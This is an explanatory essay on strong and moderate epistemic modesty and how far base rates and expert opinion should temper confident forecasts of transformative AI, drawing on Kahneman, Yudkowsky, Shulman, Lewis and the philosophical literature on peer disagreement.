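# Strong and moderate epistemic modesty: how far the outside view should temper confident forecasts of transformative AI

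## What is epistemic modesty, and what separates its strong form from its moderate form?

Epistemic modesty means trusting one's own reasoning less because similar reasoning has often turned out wrong, or because other people disagree. Psychologists who study planning recommend one version of it, and philosophers who study disagreement argue about another. In debates over the future of artificial intelligence, people usually raise it in reply to someone who sounds very sure.

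In a very confident forecast published on 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had recently put only even odds on such a system before 2029. They became more confident because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up coming from AI itself. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026),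 the group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The usual reply is that people have always said such things. Two months earlier, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) had made a version of this reply to people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity, in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. He recalls a British prime minister who expected the next war to finish off European civilisation, and H. G. Wells, who announced that the end of everything we call life was close at hand. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that a strategic nuclear war was coming and that nothing could prevent it. None of this happened. Mueller adds that today's alarmists are more guarded than Morgenthau, because they give disaster a 10% chance and can claim to have been 90% right if it hasn't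 happened in a decade.

That last jibe is a good one, but it applies to every forecast that comes with a probability, including a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain. We can grade such forecasts only as a group, by checking their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens.

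A bigger gap between Mueller's reply and the AI Futures Project's forecast is that Mueller lists failed predictions of doom, while Lifland and colleagues predicted an arrival. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A superhuman AI researcher would be a step towards it, and automating all white-collar work would come closer. AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a comparably grave and lasting loss, caused by AI. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes a study of 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, and other experts. They gave a 2.1% chance to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, and a 0.38% chance to AI causing extinction by the end of the century. A newspaper might call both events a catastrophe, but the second estimate is less than a fifth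 of the first, so the exact wording matters. Here, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, and from which the rest recovered, would not count as a catastrophe.

The same person often makes both claims, which is partly why they get confused, but each has its own probability. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a credence of 90% that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years. Suppose someone shares that 90%, treats it as a credence in transformative AI, and thinks that transformative AI, if it arrives, has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. Their credence in such a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. Mueller's failed prophets are relevant to the 5% but hardly to the 90%. To challenge the 90%, a critic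 would need some other record, perhaps of past forecasts about machines or of how often a technology has remade an economy.

### The curriculum team

The best-known case of a track record contradicting a forecast comes from outside AI. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told it many times, first at length in Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, and later by himself in *Beware the ‘inside view’*.

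In 1976 Kahneman was leading a team that was writing a high-school course on judgement and decision-making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After a year they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams that had started from scratch had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could not think of any among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten.

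Fox's estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew the history but had never connected it with the forecast. The team argued for a few minutes and then carried on as if nothing had happened. They finished eight years later. By then the Ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky named the two ways of thinking in this story. The inside view means judging a case by a model of its own details and causes, as the team did when it used the time two chapters had taken to estimate how long the remaining ones would take. The outside view means judging a case by how similar cases turned out. Those similar cases are the reference class, which here is the other curriculum teams. The base rate is the share of that class in which the outcome occurred, so by Fox's rough count the base rate for finishing at all was 60%.

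Kahneman's explanation for why the cruder method does better is that the team could not foresee what would delay them, which turned out to be divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Other teams had suffered similar troubles, so a base rate drawn from their completion times includes the effect of delays that nobody could list in advance. Kahneman calls the closeness of Fox's range to the actual eight years a fluke, and claims only that a well-chosen reference class gives a rough estimate.

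Amodei's 90% is an inside-view estimate, and he explains how he reached it. He subtracts about five percentage points for upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and another five for doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel. Kahneman thinks the more cautious members of his team did something similar when they added a few months to their estimates. This doesn't show that Amodei is as wrong as they were, but someone who doubts him can reasonably ask for a track record as well as a list of what could go wrong.

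### Two ways to use a record

After getting the base rate, Kahneman also asked Fox how the team compared with the others in skill and resources. Fox said it was below average, but not by much, and Kahneman took this to mean that the team's prospects were slightly worse than the already grim baseline. In his account, you start from the baseline and adjust. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess at her height is the average for women in the city. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre on his high school basketball team, you guess higher.

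How much higher is a matter of arithmetic. A prior is the credence someone holds before taking the evidence in question into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, joins them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that one woman in ten in the city is over five foot seven, so the prior odds that the woman is that tall are 1 to 9. Suppose too that women that tall are six times as likely as other women to have a son who plays centre. Multiplying the prior odds by six gives odds of 6 to 9, a probability of 6/15, or 40%.

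The two forms of modesty differ over whether to do this multiplication. Strong modesty requires one's credence to equal the record of a broad reference class, whatever sets the case apart. One woman in ten is that tall, so the answer stays at 10% regardless of the evidence about the son. Moderate modesty uses the reference class to set the prior, which evidence about the particular case may then change, so here the evidence about the son raises the answer from 10% to 40%.

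Strong modesty is a silly rule for judging heights. It is more appealing when people must estimate the likelihood ratio themselves, about something they badly want to be true. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes and rejects the rule, which is to find a reference class, use its record as your estimate, and deliberately leave out any argument about specifics. He grants that it sometimes works. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline, so they would have done better to use that answer and consider nothing else. A commenter under the post offered what may be the fairest summary, that the outside view is Bayesian reasoning that deliberately ignores some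 evidence to compensate for the reasoner's faults. Yudkowsky objects that self-improving AI, unlike homework, is not one of many similar cases.

The word "broad" matters in the definition of strong modesty because narrowing a reference class is another way of taking evidence into account. "Women in New York whose sons play centre" is also a reference class, and on the numbers above, its base rate for being over five foot seven is exactly 40%. A strongly modest forecaster therefore needs a reason to stop at a broad class, and people disagree about where to stop.

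### A claim with no precedent

The two rules differ by 30 points in the heights example, and they differ most when the class contains no successes. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010), taw, a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, argued that belief in the "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence that would remake the world, belongs with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, "be it good or evil", and that those beliefs have a success rate of 0%.

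A strongly modest forecaster who accepts that class must give the singularity a credence of zero. No evidence can raise that credence, since zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Even after seeing a laboratory full of machines improving themselves, the forecaster would have to keep it at zero until the singularity had happened.

A moderately modest forecaster can accept the same reference class and the same count of failures. But even a long run of failures does not show that something is impossible, so the prior will be small rather than zero. With an illustrative prior of one in a thousand, evidence that is five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false raises the credence to about half a percent. Evidence that is a hundred times as probable raises it to about 9%. Moderate modesty therefore does not by itself justify believing the claim. With a prior of one in a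 million, even the stronger evidence raises the credence only to about one in ten thousand, and for most purposes the forecaster will behave like someone whose credence is zero. But the moderate forecaster can say what would change the answer, which then depends on how small the prior should be and how strong the evidence is.

Hardly anyone seems to hold strong modesty in its pure form. Even taw proposed assigning the singularity a "very low probability", which is not zero. Yudkowsky also accused the economist Robin Hanson of using the outside view to close off debate. Hanson answered in the comments that inside and outside views lie on a continuum and that he had kept engaging with the arguments for years. Still, people do act on the strong rule without stating it. Someone who says "people have always said that" and refuses to hear more about the case is treating the record as the final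 answer.

### Past cases and other people's opinions

People easily confuse these with another kind of modesty, which concerns other people's opinions. Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), argues that one's own conviction should count for no more than that of any one epistemic peer, meaning someone about as likely as oneself to judge the question correctly. If two peers have heard each other out about a tree, and one is 80% sure that it is an oak while the other is 40% sure, both should move to 60%. This calculation doesn't use any record of past trees. This report calls the view full deference.

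Full deference and strong modesty can lead to opposite conclusions. If most of the people best placed to judge came to expect transformative AI within five years, a fully deferential person would have to expect it too, while a strongly modest person would reject the forecast because of the track record of similar ones. Something similar happened with taw, who trusted the record over the views of many fellow members of the forum.

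Lewis counts all of this as modesty. His opening example is a mother who plans to make easy money by day trading. Her child could point out that she will be betting against hedge funds, that day traders mostly do badly, or that the whole family thinks it a terrible idea. In each case the child places her in some population and infers from it how likely she is to be right, which is what Lewis means by modesty. A reader who replied to him under the EA Forum posting of *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguished using reference classes from deferring to peers, since a person can put a claim in a reference class entirely by their own judgment.

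Deference also has a milder form. Lewis credits Nick Beckstead with suggesting that "elite common sense", roughly the shared judgement of sensible and well-informed people, should serve as a prior that one departs from only for good reason. This raises the questions of where a person starts and whether their own reading of the case may then move them.

| Starting point | One's own reading of the case may not override it | One's own reading of the case may move it |
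|---|---|---|
| The record of past cases | Strong modesty | Moderate modesty |
| Other people's opinions | Full deference (Lewis) | Common sense as a prior (Beckstead) |

No author seems to use the labels "strong" and "moderate" modesty for this distinction, so it is best to treat it as this report's own. Lewis uses the "strong form" of modesty to mean full deference. LessWrong's entry on the subject first defines "modest epistemology" as the claim that average opinions are more accurate than individual ones, then restates it as giving the outside view much more weight, which merges the two rows of the table. People also use "inside view" and "outside view" for other contrasts, as the EA Forum's entry on the terms notes.

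In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), Yudkowsky attacks what he calls "modest epistemology", "a fairly diverse set of positions" whose message tends to be that you cannot expect to do what isn't usually done, since you may only be deluding yourself about being better than other people. This message appeals both to a record of past cases and to a comparison with other people. His extreme example is the software developer Hal Finney, who proposed adopting the majority view on most questions. But Finney offered this as a default and allowed departures for good and convincing reasons, which makes him less strict than Lewis. When Lewis posted his essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, one reader who was glad to see it featured worried that people would assume Yudkowsky was talking only about Lewis's strong version. The worry was reasonable, because an argument can defeat full deference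 without refuting the use of base rates as priors.

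## Does strong modesty rule out too much?

Yudkowsky thinks strong modesty rules out almost everything worth attempting and a few beliefs that nobody doubts, such as your belief that you are awake. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, his 2017 book on when a person can expect to do better than experts and institutions, he complains that advocates of modesty have hardly ever formalised their principle, so he formalises it himself as Rule M.

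### Rule M

The rule concerns how far you should trust your own reasoning. It starts with a very general belief that covers many particular ones. Yudkowsky's example is "I have an above-average epistemology", meaning a better way of deciding what to believe than most people have. One person thinks so because they have faith in the Bible, another because they have faith in the words of Mohammed, and another because they use Bayes' rule. F is the average fallibility of everyone who holds some version of the belief. Most of these people think that their own version is unlike the others and that they err less than the average. Since nearly everyone claims to be an exception, nobody may count as one. Under this rule, the person who uses Bayes' rule must put their own fallibility at F, and may not even ask how often users of Bayes' rule go wrong.

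This is strong modesty applied to the forecaster instead of the forecast, with F as the record of the class. It also gives a reason to stop at a broad class, since mistaken people also claim the features that would narrow it. The blogger Scott Alexander described the same worry in *Book Review* (2017), his review of Yudkowsky's book. In a passage that Arnold Kling reproduces in *Scott Alexander on Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Alexander writes that the outside view is when you notice that you feel right, but that "most people in the same situation as you are wrong".

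Yudkowsky argues that Rule M leads to absurd conclusions. In one example, someone builds the first superintelligent machine. Many patients in psychiatric hospitals have believed themselves far more intelligent than any human, and all of them were wrong. The machine remembers that engineers built and trained it, but patients also report unique histories, such as being chosen by God, and they too reject comparison with other patients. Under Rule M, the machine must ignore whatever sets it apart and conclude that it is a psychiatric patient.

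The other conclusion is that, under Rule M, you should think it 33% likely that you are dreaming now. Dreamers often believe that they are awake, and Yudkowsky supposes that people really are awake in 67% of the moments when they believe it. The 33% figure is too high because it counts the whole night's sleep as dreaming. If people dream for two hours a night and are awake for sixteen, the share is 2 in 18, or 11%, which is also absurd.

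A defender of Rule M could object that nobody sensible would put a computer in the same class as psychiatric patients, but changing the class doesn't help the machine much. However finely you divide the past agents who thought themselves superintelligent, every group has always been wrong, because no superintelligence has existed yet. If you narrow the class to machines of the same kind, it is empty. A broader class would do better, since some machines that were the first of their kind have worked, but Rule M gives no way to choose between the narrow class and the broad one. The example therefore counts against strong modesty itself, particularly its ban on any novel success.

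It is even harder to fault the reference class in the dream example. "Moments when someone believes they are awake" is the obvious class to use, and it includes plenty of both waking and dreaming moments. The problem is the ban on further evidence. Someone reading this page sees steady, detailed print, which most people rarely see in dreams. If such an experience is a thousand times as probable in waking life as in a dream, it turns odds of 2 to 1 in favour of being awake into 2,000 to 1. This calculation holds even though a dreamer couldn't do it. Yudkowsky similarly argues that he can use Bayesian inference to learn that he isn't a rock, even though a rock can't use it to learn that it is one.

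Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that their own dreams are vivid and full of mundane tasks, and one reported having made his argument in a dream. For them the likelihood ratio is well below a thousand. But they dispute only the size of the ratio, and under Rule M nobody may use one.

Rule M is partly right. If people who were wrong would have offered the same evidence just as confidently, that evidence has a likelihood ratio close to one and should hardly move anyone. A feeling of certainty is evidence of this kind, and so is a sincere claim that one's own case is different. A machine multiplying hundred-digit numbers in a millisecond, in front of witnesses, is much stronger evidence, because no patient can do that. Bayes' rule already handles both kinds of evidence correctly, so a moderately modest person loses nothing by dropping Rule M.

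### Google, Apple and a Harry Potter story

Yudkowsky had made a less fanciful version of this complaint in 2013, in a long LessWrong exchange with Carl Shulman, who studies risks from AI. They were arguing about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a serious chance of averting catastrophe. Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI, which by then was working on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He said he knew of no rule for telling people "you can't do that" which, applied even-handedly, would not also have ruled out Google or Apple.

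Shulman thought such a rule was easy to find. It would start with the statistics on start-ups, adjust for things like the founders' experience, and add the judgement of top venture capitalists. For Apple, he thought this would have given a medium chance of a pretty nice success, and perhaps a 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 chance of an enormous one. Google's founders would have looked promising too, because they committed heavily only once they had an algorithm with high commercial value. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked both companies after they had succeeded.

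"Someone will succeed" and "this one will succeed" are different claims. If 10,000 start-ups each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming enormous, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. A sceptic can therefore give every founder a 0.1% chance and still be almost sure that a giant will emerge. Google's success is consistent with that view, but it refutes anyone who gave every founder zero, since that implies no giant will emerge. So the Google and Apple argument works against strong modesty when the reference class contains no earlier success, but not against anyone who gives a small, nonzero probability.

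Yudkowsky (2017), in *Hero Licensing*, returned to the dispute with an invented dialogue set in 2010. His younger self is starting a Harry Potter fan story when he meets a character called Pat Modesto. A masked stranger from 2014 says the story will have more reviews than any of the other 500,000 or so Harry Potter stories on its site, receive at least 15 million page views, and draw a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad to MIRI's workshops. The younger Yudkowsky gives a 10% chance to a result at least that good, while Pat gives it 0.1% and considers that extremely generous.

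Pat assumes that nine-tenths of the stories are bad and nine-tenths of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. On Pat's reckoning, a good writer who tries hard will be in the top tenth of those, and so has a 1 in 500 chance of being the best. Competition from other sites lowers that to about 1 in 1,000. The younger Yudkowsky has no such calculation and estimates his odds from the bets he would make. He would happily bet on the story at 20 to 1 and would be nervous about offering anyone else 4 to 1, so he settles on 9 to 1 against, near the geometric mean of the two. When Pat presses him for reasons, he says he has private information, because he knows what book he is trying to write. Pat observes that crackpots also have reasons they can't communicate. The younger Yudkowsky calls this a demand to see his "hero license", meaning proof that he already has enough status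 to be allowed to try.

The story is a real one, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and by 2014 it had done what the stranger describes. Success was a hundred times as probable on the younger Yudkowsky's estimate as on Pat's, so anyone who had heard both estimates in 2010 would have strong evidence that Pat's method went wrong. But most readers have heard of the forecast only because the story succeeded. Suppose that a thousand writers had similar hopes, and that any who succeeded would write such a dialogue. If each had a 0.1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance of at least one dialogue like this. If each had a 10% chance, there would almost certainly be one. For these readers the likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6 instead of 100. The characters notice this problem, and discuss how Pat could end up with evidence that later listeners lack. There is also some doubt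 about the forecast, because Shulman said in the 2013 exchange that he hadn't heard Yudkowsky make such claims early on, and that Yudkowsky's claims changed once the demand was clear.

Yudkowsky invented the character Pat to speak for modesty, but Pat is not strongly modest. Pat would give a well-regarded fan author a 1 in 10 chance and the novelist Neil Gaiman 2 in 3. Pat's rule is to count only evidence that outsiders can check. One reader thought this still left out the fact that the author was already writing the story and finding that it went well, which not every hopeful author can say. Pat's best argument is that nobody who buys a lottery ticket can show good reason to expect to win, including the person who wins. Pat thinks modest people are doing pretty well if they are right 999,999 times in a million.

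### Ten successes in ten thousand

Whether they are doing well depends on how we keep score. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 ventures succeed. A strongly modest forecaster whose reference class holds no earlier success says 0% for all of them. To get the mean squared error, we take the gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), square it, and average the results. This forecaster is off by 1 on ten ventures and by nothing on the rest, which comes to 0.001000. Someone who says 0.1% every time gets

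(10 × 0.999² + 9,990 × 0.001²) / 10,000 = 0.000999

That is better by one part in a thousand, which nobody would notice. On this measure, strong modesty looks almost perfect.

The logarithmic score is much harsher. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who says 0.1% receives a penalty of about 6.9 for each success and 0.001 for each failure, an average of 0.0079. Someone who says 0% receives no penalty for the failures and an infinite penalty for the first success. The infinite penalty has some practical basis, because a person who really believed the 0% should be willing to stake everything they own against a penny, and they would lose it all the first time a venture succeeded.

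Suppose that half of the successes share some trait that only 1% of the failures have. The likelihood ratio is 50, so a venture with the trait has odds of success of 50 to 999 instead of 1 to 999, a probability of about 4.8%. For ventures without it, the probability falls to about 0.05%. Moderate modesty allows a forecaster to adjust for the trait in this way, but strong modesty forbids it, even when the class has a record of 0.1% instead of zero.

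| Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for every venture | 0.001000 | Infinite |
| 0.1% for every venture | 0.000999 | 0.0079 |
| 4.8% with the trait, 0.05% without | 0.000976 | 0.0063 |

Even the last forecaster expects about 95% of the ventures with the trait to fail, but knowing about the trait can matter a lot to an investor. If each success pays back a hundred times the stake, investing a dollar in every venture turns $10,000 into $1,000, while investing a dollar only in those with the trait turns $105 into $500, a gain that the investor who says 0% would miss.

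Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022) describes people who have drifted into giving rare events a 0% chance. A security guard stops checking noises because they are always the wind. A futurist dismisses every prediction of upheaval. They are right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander thinks you could replace each of them with a rock that has the right words written on it, because their job was to catch the exceptions. In one of his fables, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. The queen punishes vulcanologists who raise false alarms and promotes those who always say that all is well, and after 500 years only the second kind are left. The chance of no eruption in 500 years is 0.999^500, or 61%, so people who never looked at the volcano could easily have a perfect record.

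Alexander also warns of a false consensus. You may begin 99.9% sure that nothing will happen, hear several experts agree, and end up 99.999% sure, which multiplies the odds by a hundred. But if all the experts relied on the same rule of thumb as you, the odds should not have changed.

In his reply, *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the futurist would not be the best forecaster if anyone kept score, because the first real upheaval would ruin his Brier score (the mean squared error above). That is true of the logarithmic score, but the squared error on a single question can never exceed 1, which is why the 0% forecaster was penalised so little. Mowshowitz's better objection is that these rules of thumb may not be right 99.9% of the time. Someone who dismisses every perpetual motion machine will always be right, but Alexander's professional sceptic also dismisses proposed Covid treatments.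 Nothing in physics prevents those from working, and Mowshowitz doubts that she would be right about them even 98% of the time. His position is moderate modesty in practice, since he would still put a rock on the best forecaster's desk as a reminder not to get overexcited, but expects a sensible guard to ignore the rock when someone shouts "Stop! Thief!"

A long run of good results can mislead just as a long run of failures can. In a later dialogue, *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky imagines an investment scheme run by Bernie Bankman, who has so far repaid his investors. The scheme's defender dismisses doubts about Bankman as mere theory. But a fraudster would also repay the first few investors to attract more, so the repayments are weak evidence of honesty. An investor who followed strong modesty and looked only at this record would have to put the chance of a default at zero.

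### The crackpot's exception

The best case for a strict rule is that people are bad at deciding when to break it. Yudkowsky quotes a dialogue by the blogger Ozy Brennan in which one speaker claims to have discovered how to take over the world using only their mind and a toothpick. The other objects that nobody has ever done that, and the first replies that the people before them were irrational. The other points out that those people thought they were rational too. When the first speaker answers that the difference is being right, the other says that those people also thought they were right.

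The 10,000 ventures show how much damage this can do. Suppose the trait is now the founder's own conviction of being special. All 10 successful founders have it, but so do 90% of the failures. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1, so the conviction should raise the probability of success from 0.1% to 0.11%. If these founders all treat it as equal in strength to the earlier trait, they will each put their probability of success at 4.8%. Even if everyone else correctly says 0%, the mean squared error is about 0.003, three times the error from saying 0% for every venture. So a forecaster who can't tell strong evidence from weak would do better to always use the base rate. Gregory Lewis uses the record of contrarians to make a similar case against defying experts.

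A strict rule can also do more good than harm, even if it is sometimes wrong. One of Alexander's characters is a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin. Mowshowitz estimates that she would see 160,000 patients in forty years and miss perhaps three fatal cancers, one of which nobody could have prevented. She would also spare many people needless tests and treatment. A reader of *Hero Licensing* raised a different concern, about bystanders hearing that amateurs can outdo scientists. This reader thought that most people can't tell which parts of science are trustworthy, so they will trust either all of it or none of it, and it is better that they trust all of it.

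Yudkowsky answers with Flon's Law, a saying among programmers that no language, past or future, makes it the least bit difficult to write bad code. He thinks the same is true of advice about reasoning, since a crackpot can misuse any of it, and advice designed around crackpots will be bad advice. He adds that people who want to go astray will just reject modesty. Meanwhile, modesty may hold back people who were already too timid. Yudkowsky says that when he gives advice in person, he tells people to be more ambitious about nine times as often as he warns them against overconfidence. One person he told to be more ambitious liked physics but was training to be a nurse, because nursing was sure to work out.

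Flon's Law is an exaggeration, as one of his readers complained. Some programming languages check parts of a program automatically, which makes certain mistakes much harder to make. Forecasters can use similar safeguards without discarding evidence. They can write the forecast down before the outcome, state in advance what would change their minds, and let someone else judge whether the supposedly special trait is there. Medical researchers use a similar safeguard when they keep both doctors and patients from knowing who got the drug.

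The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* (2017) suggests that there are probably useful ways to instil modesty in people who should have more of it, although doing so isn't easy. One commenter on Yudkowsky's argument said that occasionally wondering whether he was a crank kept him from being too sure of his ideas. *Book review* also criticises Yudkowsky for treating the inside and outside views as opposed, whereas the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied unusually accurate forecasters, advises people to balance them.

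Yudkowsky is right that the existence of crackpots is no reason to ignore good evidence, but he dismisses the worry behind the objection too quickly. People do overrate the evidence that they are special, so it makes sense to discount it heavily, especially when nobody else can check it. This justifies a likelihood ratio close to one for a founder's conviction, but not for a trait that an investor can verify.

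### Who actually believes it?

Perhaps nobody accepts strong modesty outright. Even taw did not give the singularity a credence of zero, and Yudkowsky had to write Rule M himself. Shulman, who argued with him at length, agreed that people can and should use evidence beyond the most solid reference classes. Yudkowsky also describes someone who proposed that we all treat our own opinions as one signal among many, with no reason to think ours better than average. This person answered "Just no" when Yudkowsky asked why they didn't then believe in God, as most people do.

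One reader found this unsurprising, because a modest person would be suspicious of a principle as sweeping as Rule M and would recommend self-doubt only to certain people on certain questions. If that is right, Yudkowsky has refuted a position that almost nobody holds, and most of his disagreement with modest people remains.

People are more likely to practise strong modesty out of habit than to defend it as a principle. The doctor in one of Alexander's fables used to examine her patients properly, but she got sloppy because they always recovered anyway. She would surely still agree that some patients are seriously ill. Because Alexander offers fables instead of evidence about real experts, he shows how people might fall into the habit but not how many have. Forecasting contests, which do keep score, are a better guide to how common it is.

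You can at least test whether a particular person has the habit by asking what would change their mind. Yudkowsky asked Shulman for the least impossible thing Yudkowsky could do that would count against Shulman's way of estimating. After they had talked past each other for a while, Shulman said he would call his model badly wrong if independent AI experts, blinded as far as possible to whose work they were judging, found MIRI's workshops many times more productive than comparably qualified researchers. Yudkowsky replied that academics are terrible judges of anything that doesn't come with overwhelming evidence.

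## Should the opinions of experts replace one's own?

Shulman's test left the decision to independent AI experts, whom Yudkowsky didn't trust to make it. Gregory Lewis thinks we should nearly always trust experts over ourselves. His *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues for full deference, which treats you as one peer among many, so your own reading of the arguments usually gets hardly any weight.

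### Why Adam should move to 60%

In Lewis's example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. To show that both should move to 60%, Lewis introduces Oliver, who knows only their estimates and that they are peers. Oliver has no reason to favour either of them, so he says 60%. Over 10,000 such trees, he would make smaller errors this way than by always favouring Adam or always favouring Beatrice. Adam also knows that Beatrice is his peer. He can add only his reasons, perhaps the shape of the leaves, but Beatrice has heard them and remains unconvinced. If Adam stays at 80%, Oliver could expect to win money by betting against him.

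Lewis argues that Adam does better to leave the 60% average unadjusted because it already takes the leaves into account. Adam's own estimate of 80% summarises everything he noticed about the tree, and it makes up half of the average. If he raised the average because of the leaves, he would count them twice.

This argument is much weaker when the two people have different evidence. Suppose both started at 50%, then Adam saw only the leaves and Beatrice saw only the bark. Adam's 80% implies the leaves have a likelihood ratio of 4, and Beatrice's 40% implies the bark has a ratio of 2/3. If the leaves and bark are independent evidence, together they give odds of 8 to 3, or 73%, so the average of the two estimates, 60%, would be too low. Lewis admits in a footnote that plain averaging isn't quite the right rule, and he borrows an example from Hal Finney. Two people each see one of two tossed coins,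 and both see heads. Each reports a 50% chance that both coins are heads. Anyone who had seen tails would have reported 0%, so after hearing each other they should both move to 100%.

The case for averaging gets stronger as the number of peers grows. Lewis compares people to cheap thermometers, which give a better reading if you use several. If their errors are independent and centre on the truth, the average of n readings has an expected error smaller by a factor of √n, so ten readings cut the error to about a third and a hundred cut it to a tenth. But people who read the same articles and talk to each other make similar mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred opinions still has about 71% of one person's error, which is about the same as the average of two independent opinions.

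On this view, experts' opinions deserve more than equal weight, just as someone with a sundial should defer to an atomic clock. Lewis answers the frequent objection that experts are biased by asking, "How are you better?" An amateur economist may be just as ideological as a professional one, and knows less economics. Someone who has found a new argument should guess how confident the experts would be in the conclusion after hearing it, adopt that credence, and then check the guess by showing them the argument.

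Some people have a reputation for defying experts and turning out to be right. Lewis thinks their bold guesses, like those of venture capitalists, come true more often than chance but less than half the time. This is only an impression, since he doesn't name these people or count their guesses, and he notes that some may just have been lucky. He still thinks that confidence in a consensus should fall, sometimes a lot, when a good contrarian attacks it. Suppose that one in fifty claims against a consensus is true, but one in five of this contrarian's are. Their next claim is still probably wrong, but it has a 20% chance of being right instead of 2%. If the claim is that AI will wipe out humanity, a 20% chance is more than enough to worry about.

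### Do peers have to split the difference?

Many philosophers accept less than Lewis asks for. The most impressive support for him is a theorem. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib (2015) reproduces, explain that this might be so because someone's opinion summarises everything they know, so hearing it can remove any disagreement that comes from different information.

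The theorem also assumes that both people are perfect Bayesians, and people who argue about AI rarely meet even its requirement of shared priors. One might start from two centuries of fairly steady economic growth and another from the growth of computing power. They may then disagree about transformative AI before they look at any particular evidence, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends the equal weight view, that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend, whom you had considered as good a judge as you, watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, then after a hundred such disagreements you could conclude that you had been right about 70 times and your friend only about 30. You would have good evidence that you were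 the better judge without checking a single result. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that you should be only 50% confident.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose that the evidence supports a credence of 20%, and that one peer gives 20% while the other carelessly gives 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, as if they had reasoned equally well. In another case, the evidence supports 30%, but both peers misread it, one giving 70% and the other 90%. Both then move to 80%, and the equal weight view seems to imply that this is reasonable. Kelly instead proposes the total evidence view, on which you weigh your peers' opinions together with the evidence they were judging.

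David Christensen sides with Elga. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* he defends a principle he calls Independence. When you decide how far to trust someone who disagrees with you, you should set aside the reasoning that led you to your own view. Otherwise you could dismiss a whole room of experts on the grounds that your claim is true, so they must all be wrong. Christensen agrees with Kelly that the pair at 80% are being unreasonable. But he thinks equal weight is only a rule for responding to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion, and nobody should expect it to repair earlier mistakes. He also denies that it always means splitting the difference. If you are 92% sure of something and learn that a peer reached 91% in much the same way, you should become more confident, because your peer has in effect checked your work.

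An outsider to the AI debate mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute, because Kelly agrees that the number of people who disagree with you matters. He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof and shows it separately to one colleague after another, all of whom wrongly reject it. She should become less sure of it even though she is right. As the number of independent peers grows, their opinions eventually outweigh the original evidence. On Kelly's view, you might reasonably hold out against one AI researcher, but hardly against hundreds who had reached their opinions separately.

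Elga allows a bigger exception. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about linked questions, such as whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she doesn't expect Beth to judge abortion as well as she does. Beth therefore isn't her peer on abortion, and Ann need not give Beth's opinion equal weight. If Ann tries to set aside all the linked questions as well, she has no settled basis for judging Beth.

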